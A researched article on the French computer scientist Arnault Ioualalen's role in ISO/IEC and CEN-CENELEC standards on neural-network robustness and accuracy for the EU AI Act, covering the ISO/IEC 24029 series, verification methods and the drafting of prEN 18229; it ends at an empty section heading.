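# Arnault Ioualalen's role in AFNOR and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 standards for the EU AI Act

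## How AI Act standards are written, and how Ioualalen came to take part

Arnault Ioualalen is a French computer scientist and the chief executive of Numalis, a company in Montpellier that sells software for checking neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most current AI. He edits ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks, their ability to maintain their performance when inputs or conditions change. He also contributes to the European standards that will help companies show compliance with the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. French experts join the international and European standards committees through AFNOR, the French national standards body.

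### From Article 15 to the Official Journal

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure, education and justice. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. Accuracy means how correctly the system does its task under its intended conditions. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article gives no figures or tests, so it doesn't tell the maker of a neural network that spots obstacles on a railway line how much rain or camera noise the network must withstand, or how to measure that.

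Since the 1980s, European product law has divided the work between legislators, who set the essential requirements, and standards bodies, which write the technical detail in harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. For the AI Act, the Commission sent standardisation request M/593 to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, and later amended it as M/613. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Ioualalen's work relates to accuracy and, above all, robustness.

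CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, about two months after the Act was proposed, drafts the standards. Its working groups write a draft and revise it in response to comments from national experts. The draft then goes to public enquiry, when national bodies invite comments in their own countries and vote on it. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately, according to the Commission's Q&A, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses that cover them.

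Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way. Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, argued in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association for AI, that the presumption still gives standards a "quasi-regulatory" dimension. She also noted complaints that standards bodies adopt them without an open democratic procedure. The EU's Court of Justice held in the James Elliott case in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The people who decide the wording on robustness therefore decide much of what "appropriate" will mean in practice.

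### What an expert, an editor and a delegation can decide

Only national standards bodies vote in a CEN technical committee. Each may send up to three delegates, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026). The Commission, partner organisations, liaison organisations and ISO and IEC attend as observers. Several EU officials have registered as counsellors in JTC 21. They attend plenary and working-group meetings and point out mismatches with the Act, but take no part in drafting.

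Individual specialists join one level down, in the working groups, and apply through their national body. In France this is done through AFNOR's national AI committee, the CNIA, which AfIA's bulletin identifies as the French point of liaison with JTC 21. The most relevant group here is WG 4, on foundational and societal aspects. It is responsible for the AI trustworthiness framework, the draft series prEN 18229, which includes the accuracy and robustness requirements. The framework serves five of the ten requested subjects, from record-keeping to robustness, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that funds standards work. The call invited specialists to join either WG 4 or WG 3, the engineering group. WG 4's convenor, Enrico Panai, is an officer of the French AI committee, according to a speaker's biography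 in *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* (2024), a programme from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC.

ISO/IEC SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the same joint committee, writes international standards alongside the European work. Its members include the United States, China, Japan and India, and its own working group on trustworthiness writes the 24029 series. JTC 21's scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption in Europe. The Commission prefers international standards but orders new ones where those do not fit the Act. It ordered a new standard for quality management because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, differ from those of the Act.

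A single national committee can contribute to both international and European standards. Luxembourg's standards agency, ILNAS, offers members of its AI committee access to both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to its *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In France, Marc Fiammante, a retired IBM engineer, has taken part in AFNOR's SC 42 work since it began and also convened a JTC 21 group on sustainable AI. An expert who works at both levels can bring an idea, or a whole method, from the international text to the European one.

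An expert can propose wording, comment and argue, but the text changes only when the group reaches consensus. An editor maintains the draft, incorporates comments and often suggests how to reconcile them, which gives the editor some influence over phrasing and structure. The committee still decides the content, and it appoints its editors and can replace them. A national delegation does have a vote, but it is one of many.

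*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), from the October 2024 meeting in Versailles, lists objections and abstentions by country. France objected to the registration of a technical report on data profiles, but the committee registered it anyway. SC 42 also re-appointed Ioualalen as project editor of ISO/IEC 24029-3, one of 27 such appointments at the meeting. Work on that part was going slowly. Filip (2024) told the plenary in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* that the trustworthiness group had cancelled two project meetings for lack of contributions. The group had also planned to recommend a ballot on a fifth part of the series, but by the end of the week it had postponed this because more work was needed. An editor alone can do little about either problem, since the text has to come from other experts and the ballot from the committee.

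### France's bid for influence

The French state was open about its interest in who fills these seats. Under a *Grand Défi* (Grand Challenge) on securing and certifying AI, it funded an industrial consortium, Confiance.ai, to develop tools, and gave AFNOR the task of building a favourable environment of standards. The French AI association Hub France IA sets out the aims in *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), its report on workshops held with AFNOR. AFNOR was to draw up a national strategy, bring companies and researchers, including start-ups, into the drafting, and increase France's influence to promote standards of interest to the country. The trade publication ActuIA put the government's commitment at €1.2 million.

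AFNOR received its mandate in May 2021 and consulted 260 French organisations and experts that summer, according to slides it presented at a conference of ATEE (2025), a French energy and environment association. The resulting roadmap has six lines of work. Standards on trust come first, and their priority characteristics include robustness, security, safety, explainability, transparency and fairness. For each characteristic, AFNOR wanted a definition, a description of the concept, technical requirements, and metrics with matching checks. The roadmap was probably published in spring 2022, since ActuIA's *AFNOR* page dates its article on the newly published roadmap to 25 April 2022. Hub France IA gives March 2021, which cannot be right if the mandate came in May.

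Hub France IA argues in its report that companies that take part through AFNOR can anticipate how engineers will interpret the law and, "above all", define the terms that will become the law's de facto requirements. The report names the characteristics of trustworthy AI as one subject on which France was already leading European work. AFNOR's later *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) presents standardisation as a pillar of industrial policy and ties it to sovereignty.

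Few French organisations were ready to supply the experts. Participants in the workshops, most of which took place in late 2022 and early 2023, rated AI users' knowledge of standards as nil. Suppliers knew more but feared the cost of buying and applying standards, which they thought small firms could hardly afford. Ioualalen was useful because he headed a small company and already edited an international standard on one of the priority subjects.

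### From avionics code to neural networks

Ioualalen came to the subject through research on rounding errors. He took research master's degrees in computer science in 2007 and mathematics in 2009, then a doctorate in computer science in 2012, on numerical accuracy, under Matthieu Martel. He also taught and did research at the University of Perpignan. A computer stores most real numbers to a limited number of digits, so each operation can add a small error, and two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results in a program. In critical software, this can have serious consequences. Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests* describes the Patriot missile failure of 1991, in which a small clock error led to a miss of some 600 metres and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran, and the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501 in 1996, after the software tried to convert a 64-bit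 number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it.

Ioualalen and Martel founded Numalis in 2015 to turn the doctoral work into an industrial product that would make critical avionics code more accurate. They drew on abstract interpretation, which is a formal method. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove a property for every input in a defined set instead of testing samples. The analysis computes with ranges. For example, if a program doubles a value between 0.4 and 0.6 and then subtracts 0.5, the result must lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

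A neural network is also a long chain of arithmetic, so the same reasoning can bound how far its output moves when its input varies within set limits. With support from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, Numalis extended its work to proving the robustness of neural networks. Its technique changed much less than its market, which helps explain why Ioualalen, a specialist in floating-point code, ended up editing an AI standard.

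He has been an expert in SC 42 since 2018, according to his biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. On 6 February 2020 he spoke at a conference of AFNET, a French association for digital industry, on using formal methods to validate the robustness of neural networks. Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen's intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020), the company's report of the talk, presents standardising this validation as essential if AI is to be used in systems with high safety requirements. Thirteen months later, and two months before the state gave AFNOR its mandate, Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) announced the first part of the series, with Ioualalen as editor, as the first AI standard "pushed by France". The national strategy therefore did not bring him into standards work, but it did give that work more political weight in France.

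His European role came later, most likely starting between the summers of 2021 and 2023. JTC 21 did not exist before June 2021. The biography that dates his SC 42 work describes him as "more recently" involved in the European standards for the AI Act. That biography comes from a June workshop, probably the one in 2023, since another speaker's biography describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as still under development.

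### How well the record supports each role

The editorship is well supported. SC 42's resolution names him for part 3, and Filip's report names him as editor of parts 1 and 2 as well. Both are the committee's own working documents, and neither promotes Numalis. The starting date of 2018 has weaker support because it comes from a speaker biography, which speakers usually supply themselves, but it is consistent with the report of the AFNET talk, which introduced him as an SC 42 expert in early 2020.

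The evidence for his role in JTC 21 is weaker. ISO/IEC JTC 1's programme of December 2024 calls him a contributor to the European trustworthy AI framework, and SIDO's *Arnault Ioualalen*, a speaker's page from a Lyon trade fair, has much the same sentence. Numalis's standardisation page goes further, describing him as an active contributor whose work targets the robustness requirements in particular. These statements probably all come from him or his company, so their agreement adds little support. The Numalis page also gets dates wrong, listing the first two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 as published in 2019 and 2021 instead of 2021 and 2023. Still, the claim is modest and plausible, because WG 4 was looking for robustness specialists and he edited the international series on the subject.

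Few documents record Ioualalen's place in AFNOR, but the indirect evidence for it is strong. An exhibitor's entry for World AI Cannes lists AFNOR among the bodies he works with, along with the French health authority, HAS. SC 42 records him under France, and experts join both SC 42 and JTC 21 through their national bodies, so it is hard to see how he could hold these roles without AFNOR. It is unclear when he joined its AI committee or whether he has ever held an office there.

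Ioualalen has also discussed the subject in French. Numalis' *Exchange with Arnault Ioualalen* announces an episode of the podcast *IA pas que de la data* on the AI Act, the definition of robust AI and ISO standards. The company's *Arnault Ioualalen as a guest in Yuri & Betty* announces an interview on regulation, which its summary describes as essential for innovation and consumer safety. Neither summary mentions who proposed what in committee.

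Working drafts and committee exchanges are confidential. In November 2024, for instance, JTC 21 circulated a working draft of the trustworthiness framework to the national bodies' experts and gave them four weeks to comment, as one of its contributors wrote in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). Outsiders could learn that the draft existed and find its document number, but they could not trace a clause to Ioualalen or anyone else.

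## The ISO/IEC robustness standards Ioualalen edits

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is easier to examine than the European drafts because much of its text is public. It has three parts so far. Part 1, a technical report from March 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, a standard from August 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. According to Numalis, Ioualalen's task as editor of all three is to help the experts reach international consensus on them.

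### Part 1: three kinds of evidence

The overview report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system could do this, so developers first have to say what theirs should withstand. Asking for robustness to any input unlike the training data is too vague, since a road-sign classifier might cope with unfamiliar signs but fail on X-rays. Once developers have a goal and a way to measure it, they plan the tests, run them and interpret the results. If the system falls short, they return to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. Part 3 would limit such changes by requiring thresholds to be set before the assessment begins.

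SC 42 sorted the available methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on a reference dataset and again on data from changed conditions, then compare the two. Formal methods use proofs instead of measurements. Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement, and another assessor may not be able to reproduce the result. A factory could use statistics to estimate how many defective parts an inspection network misses, a proof to show that the network's output stays within safety limits, and a field trial to find out whether operators are satisfied with its behaviour. None of these methods measures robustness as a whole, so assessors usually combine them.

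Part 1 also distinguishes stability from robustness. A stable system keeps the same output when its input changes, but that output may be wrong. For example, a network that labels every camera image "track clear" is stable, but it is wrong whenever the track is blocked. SC 42 still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes a system more predictable. Part 1 is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements.

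### Part 2: properties over a domain

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), does set requirements. SC 42 prepared it in collaboration with JTC 21, which made later European use easier. Its requirements depend on the domain, the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the network's environment. For a face detector, the attributes might be a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face visible. Developers must clearly define and bound these attributes, because nobody can prove how a network behaves in "normal lighting" without specifying a range of brightness.

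Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A developer can ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays "car" when the image rotates by up to 5 degrees, or an open one, such as how far the image can rotate before the label changes. The developer must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Two networks can be compared only if they perform the same task and the developer checks the same objective on the same domain. The developer also needs to know what the answer should be, so the check suits classification better than chaotic systems, where small input changes should change the output.

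Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. It suits networks that predict a number, such as the remaining life of a hydraulic pump. The developer sets a threshold, such as a change of at most 20 hours in the estimate when the sensor readings vary by 5%, and checks that the network meets it over the whole domain.

Relevance concerns which inputs matter most to an output. The developer of a network that recognises vehicles, for example, may want to confirm that the network relies on the wheels and not on the road behind them. Relevance is the least objective of the properties, because two networks can rank the inputs very differently and experts may accept both rankings. ISO/IEC (2023) therefore recommends a procedure for settling disagreements, such as a vote.

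Reachability describes whether an agent controlled by the network can enter a given set of states over many steps, for instance whether an aircraft following a collision-avoidance network can ever hit another. The answer depends on a model of the environment as well as on the network, because each action changes the network's next input.

Most checks are local, meaning they start from one test input and cover its neighbourhood. A proof that one photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated doesn't cover another photograph. A global property covers all possible inputs, but it is practical mainly where each input has a clear meaning, as with the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft. The valid values for a single pixel are much harder to define.

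### Proof, counterexample or no answer

To check whether a network meets a requirement, developers describe the network as a mathematical function, write the requirement in the same language and run a tool on both. The tool may return a proof that no input in the domain breaks the requirement, or a counterexample, which is an input that does break it. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

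A very small network shows how all three arise. It has two inputs, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and two internal units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

The network outputs class A if m = h1 + h2 − 0.5 is positive. Here h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.7, so m is 0.5 and the output is A.

If each input can vary by ±0.1, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval propagation, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, uses these ranges to compute the range of each later value in the network. The smallest possible difference between the inputs is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Similarly, h2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 0.5 puts m between 0.1 and 0.9. Because m is always positive, the network chooses A for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

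| Variation of each input | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Interval bound on m | True range of m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.9] | [0.3, 0.7] | Proof |
| ±0.15 | [0, 0.6] | [0.4, 1.0] | [−0.1, 1.1] | [0.2, 0.8] | Inconclusive |
| ±0.3 | [0, 0.9] | [0.1, 1.3] | [−0.4, 1.7] | [−0.1, 1.1] | Counterexample, if a search finds x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.2 |

At ±0.15 the bound includes negative values, although the true minimum of m is 0.2 and the class never changes. This happens because the method bounds h1 and h2 separately, even though both use the same x2. It sets x2 to 0.35 to minimize h1 and to 0.05 to minimize h2, but no real input can have both values. The calculated range is therefore an over-approximation, containing every output the network can produce and some it cannot. This makes a proof safe to rely on, but a negative value in the range may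 not correspond to a real failure.

The tool can prove stability by splitting the range of x2 at 0.2 and analysing each half separately, which raises the lower bound on m to 0.05 in both. A tool that kept the formulas instead of only the ranges would cancel x2 and reduce m to 2x1 − 0.5. Plain intervals can prove stability only for variations below 0.125, although the network is stable for any variation below 0.25. In a large network, the excess grows from layer to layer, and the number of possible splits can become enormous.

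### Part 3: measuring robustness from samples

Work on Part 3 began on 22 August 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is dated 8 December 2025. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development at stage 40.60, when voting on the draft closes. The Serbian standards institute's page for the standard dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

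The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, background noise, a poor microphone and rare English loanwords are in-domain conditions. Austrian German is out of distribution, but developers may still test it so that users know what to expect. A change in the mix of inputs can also be out of distribution, for instance if 80% of speakers are men when the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the draft introduces such shifts as out-of-distribution and then discusses them again under in-domain assessment.

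Developers must specify and document their robustness objectives and metrics at the outset. They should also set and justify thresholds then, or at the latest during design, based on a first measurement of performance. The draft gives no numerical thresholds. A threshold depends on the task, the context and existing good practice, so the developer is left with much of the difficult judgement. Part 3 contributes by making the developer commit to a threshold before seeing the final results.

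Testers then measure how far performance drops under each perturbation separately, where possible, and under meaningful combinations. Suppose an obstacle detector is 97% accurate in clear weather, 94% in rain and 93% with camera noise, and its developer allows a drop of five percentage points. The detector passes both separate tests, but it fails the combined test if accuracy falls to 85% when rain and noise occur together. Testers must also compare the results for each part of the domain with that part's own threshold, so that good results in daylight don't offset poor ones at dusk.

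Other methods in the draft test responses directly. A tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text, or add a random web address to a social media post, and count how often the output changes. Reliability engineering methods use simulation to search for rare failures and estimate their probability. The draft also covers measures based on how well the data separate into classes or how curved the network's output space is, but recommends these only for comparing models.

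After release, operators must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a network keeps learning, they have to test each update on both the old and the new data. Moving a network to different hardware also calls for a check, because a chip that stores numbers with fewer digits can change the results. Ioualalen studied this kind of problem in his doctorate.

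Testing a sample of inputs can never rule out failure entirely. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent inputs from the conditions of use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would fail about 100 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, although techniques for finding rare events can reduce the number.

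The draft's pass rule takes little account of this. It compares the measured failure rate with the threshold and sets no minimum number of tests or confidence level. On a literal reading, ten tests without a failure would satisfy a threshold of 0.1%. The requirement for representative data offers some protection, but a stated confidence level would offer more.

### How far proof answers "probably"

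Numalis states in company slides that in critical applications, "'probably' safe is unacceptable". The arithmetic above supports part of that claim. Rare failures matter when a system makes millions of decisions, or when an attacker searches for a bad input instead of drawing inputs at random. A proof rules out every bad input in the set, including those no tester would think to try. Numalis still accepts testing, and its slides place statistical metrics such as accuracy beside formal ones such as stability, with both going into the same audit report.

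A proof covers only the perturbations that someone specified. If an engineer proves that a runway detector tolerates a certain amount of pixel noise, the proof doesn't extend to fog, a dirty lens or snow on the markings. Statistical methods have an advantage for conditions like fog, which is hard to define mathematically, because a tester can collect foggy images instead.

Researchers have found a partial workaround for this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark from the annual competition for verification tools. The benchmark joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator produces slanted versions of a digit, and the tool has to prove that the classifier identifies all of them correctly. This allows proofs about more realistic changes than pixel noise,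 but how well each proof applies to the real change depends on how accurately the generator imitates it.

The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the network, while the deployed network runs on a computer with limited precision. For 2026 the competition's organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples because rounding could in principle let two contradictory answers both count as correct. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the software does the calculation. Verification tools can also contain bugs, and two of the benchmarks exist mainly to expose false proofs.

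SC 42's position is more modest than Numalis's slogan. The introduction to Part 2 describes formal methods as complementary to other methods, and Part 3 describes statistical methods the same way. Numalis is right that sampling can't provide a guarantee, but a developer with a proof still relies on a judgement that the specified conditions match the real ones. That judgement is fairly safe for a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, but much less safe for a camera on a train.

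### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Computation time is the other main limit. The lecture slides *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation* note that exact verification of networks built from units like h1 and h2 is NP-complete. The time every known exact method takes can increase very rapidly as the network grows. Abstract interpretation is faster because it accepts some inconclusive answers, but Ladner and colleagues report that a single proof can still take several days.

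Neural network verification is growing quickly. Eight teams took part in the 2025 contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, which were tested on 3,618 questions across 30 benchmarks. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, came third. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so better tools may now arrive faster.

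The benchmarks give a rough idea of what the tools can attempt. The classic one has 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Its questions originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2026 rules allow 116 seconds for each. VGGNet-16, an image classifier, is at the other extreme, with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its 18 questions cover everything from a change to one pixel to small changes across the whole image. Teams could attempt these questions, but their inclusion in the contest doesn't show that proofs at this size are routine.

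Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder still to verify. In a transformer, a mechanism called self-attention lets each part of the input affect how the network treats every other part. In 2023, ISO/IEC identified self-attention layers as the most difficult to verify, because the effects of a change multiply together and spread across positions. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two image transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them removed layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The benchmark's questions allow each colour value to change by only one step out of 255.

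The competition's main language benchmark is even smaller. Its designers wanted guarantees that a chatbot would recognise when a user asks whether it is human, since EU law requires it to disclose that it isn't. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to decide whether the sentence asks that question. The tools verify only the classifier. To define the domain that the proof covers, the designers generated variants of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. A rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

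*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar assessment. Solvers and abstract interpretation work only on small networks so far, and nobody has an adequate mathematical description of changes in wording that preserve meaning. The paper still expects researchers to become able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Current research includes work on tighter approximations in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and on guaranteed limits on the probability of failure in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). According to its slides, Numalis offers its technology for images, time series and tables, while language applications are still in research and development.

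## Turning the ISO/IEC texts into European accuracy and robustness requirements

The methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series can support a presumption of conformity only through a harmonised standard. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text unchanged, adopt it with European changes, or write a new standard that refers to it.

In an identical adoption, CEN and CENELEC add only a short foreword and an endorsement notice to the ISO/IEC text. An adoption with changes keeps most of the text, but JTC 21 could, for instance, replace a definition that conflicts with the AI Act. A new European standard can cite an ISO/IEC text only as background, or as a normative reference, which makes some or all of the cited content a requirement. The logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has a normative reference to the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logs, so a provider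 that follows the logging part will need both documents.

JTC 21 chose to write its own overall standard on trustworthiness. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), it declined to develop this standard and the one on risk management jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

JTC 21 can also adopt an international standard and write a European one on the same subject. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it put ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, out for direct adoption in November 2025, when prEN 18286, the fuller quality management standard for the Act, was already at public enquiry. So an ISO/IEC standard can become a European one without helping much with compliance with the Act.

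### The European status of each ISO/IEC part

Part 1 is the only part of the robustness series that has completed European adoption. CEN approved this ISO/IEC overview report on 17 December 2023, and the European edition, CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023, reproduces the text unchanged. Its adoption has little legal effect because, as the 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) notes, documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the report a harmonised standard at one point, but the report sets no requirements that could give it that role.

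The European adoption of Part 2 stalled at an early stage. The register entry for prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes an identical adoption and lists no stage after the preliminary review, which closed on 10 January 2023, so the project probably opened in 2022. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Part 2 was still not a European standard. ILNAS's July 2026 list of major JTC 21 standards also omits it, though that list is selective, since it leaves out Part 1 too. There is no public explanation for the halt and no sign of a new attempt.

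The plan for Part 3 is less clear. In December 2025, ETUC listed it as an ISO/IEC-led project of JTC 21's engineering group, which suggests the committee at least wants to follow the work. But the British draft of February 2026 is numbered BS ISO/IEC 24029-3, without the "EN" that marks a European adoption. The Greek standards body also circulated the text under its ISO/IEC number alone. A European edition may still follow, but these drafts don't indicate that one is planned.

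JTC 21 can use the methods even though the European editions are missing, because a European standard can cite an international one directly or restate its requirements.

### From one framework to five parts

JTC 21 started with a single trustworthiness framework. The German register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates it to 20 March 2024. According to StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, the framework was to set general requirements and serve as an entry point to more detailed standards on robustness, accuracy and other subjects. JTC 21 then split it into Part 1, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, which covered accuracy and robustness and which DIN dates to 15 May 2025.

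In December 2025 the committee expected Part 2 to go to public enquiry on 11 February 2026. That enquiry doesn't appear to have taken place, and JTC 21 divided the framework further. In March 2026 Part 3 covered both transparency and human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute's register, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By the end of May, Part 3 covered only human oversight. DIN dates the new projects for accuracy and robustness, Parts 4 and 5, to 4 August 2026.

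| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Item in the Commission's request | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 3 | Public enquiry, from 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | 4 | German draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 5 | German draft dated September 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 6 | Project opened August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | 7 | Project opened August 2026, no draft listed |

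The registers list Part 2 under different titles. DIN still calls it "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary on the same page describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same summary under the title "Transparency", and ILNAS uses that title too. DIN probably kept the old title when JTC 21 reused the project for a different subject. Anyone who orders the German draft of Part 2 for its robustness requirements will most likely receive the transparency standard.

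JTC 21 has given no public reason for the split. Each new part corresponds to one of items 3 to 7 in the Commission's request, in the order listed in StandICT.eu's call for experts. This should make it easier to check each text against the Act. The split also allows the parts on logging, transparency and oversight to go ahead without waiting for accuracy and robustness, and the dates suggest that this was a factor in the decision.

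### What the robustness part may require

Part 5 has no public draft, so its content is known only in outline. The most specific account is in *AI robustness and accuracy in support of the AI standardisation request* by Ilyes Azouani, who directs the AI testing laboratory at CLR Labs in France and contributes to WG 4, the group responsible for the framework. He expects the standard to give providers and laboratories a common way to describe the domain of use, test edge and corner cases, and derive stability and sensitivity thresholds from the criteria for acceptable risk.

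For an obstacle detector on a train, the domain of use might include speeds up to 160 km/h, day and night, and rain up to a stated intensity. An edge case lies at one of these limits, such as the heaviest permitted rain, while a corner case combines several, such as the heaviest rain at night and at full speed. Engineers would also have to look for rare events, such as mud covering half the lens, because a sample of ordinary journeys may contain none. The AI Act's recitals suggest that a system should be able to stop safely when it is outside its domain, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes this in its robustness guide.

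The link between risk and threshold is easiest to see with a numerical output. AESIA gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Suppose the risk assessment accepts a dose that is wrong by at most 0.5 units, and the pump is already wrong by up to 0.2 units when its glucose readings are exact. Errors in the readings may then change the dose by at most:

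0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units

This is the sensitivity threshold, which the developer has to check across the whole domain of use. If doctors accept a total error of only 0.3 units, the threshold falls to 0.1. A less accurate pump therefore must be more robust to meet the same safety limit.

Robustness is harder to test on text. AESIA describes a test for a system that detects false complaints, where the worst mistake is to dismiss a true one. Testers select equal numbers of true and false complaints, change 5% of the words at random and measure how the output varies. These changes are easy to generate, but some will alter what a complaint alleges, so a different output may be correct. The provider would have to separate those cases from harmless rewording before the result could be good evidence of robustness.

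### Accuracy

Part 4 will contain terms, requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI systems in any sector, according to its summary on StandICT.eu. The Commission's researchers write in the JRC brief that such a standard should help providers choose suitable metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy reliably and report it in enough detail. It can't prescribe a metric for every high-risk system, but it should require evidence that the chosen one is appropriate.

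The choice matters because a single figure can hide serious errors. Suppose a test set for the obstacle detector has 10,000 images, of which 100 show an obstacle. A detector that always reports a clear track is right 99% of the time but misses every obstacle. A second detector finds 90 of the 100 obstacles and raises 60 false alarms. It is right in 9,930 cases, or 99.3%, only slightly more often than the first. But its recall, the share of obstacles it finds, is 90%, compared with zero for the first. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

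The right balance depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues write that a video filter for children should let through only harmless material, even if it blocks some acceptable videos, while the operator of a system for spotting shoplifters may tolerate false alerts to miss fewer thefts. The accuracy levels that providers must declare in the instructions for use will therefore mean little unless providers also name the metric and the test conditions. A railway operator who read only "99.3% accurate" wouldn't know that the detector misses one obstacle in ten.

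More specialised standards will supply some of the detail. ISO/IEC 23282 covers the evaluation of language systems. CEN's prEN 18281 covers computer vision and went to public enquiry in March 2026.

A robustness assessment starts from accuracy. Suppose one detector's recall falls from 95% in clear weather to 70% in fog, while another's falls from 80% to 79%. The second is more robust, but it misses more in clear weather. A provider needs acceptable accuracy and robustness, and a standard based only on the drop in recall would favour the second detector.

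Ioualalen's documented standards work concerns robustness, not accuracy. His doctorate on numerical accuracy dealt with rounding errors, which are a different subject because a program can do its arithmetic correctly and still mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

### The boundary with cybersecurity

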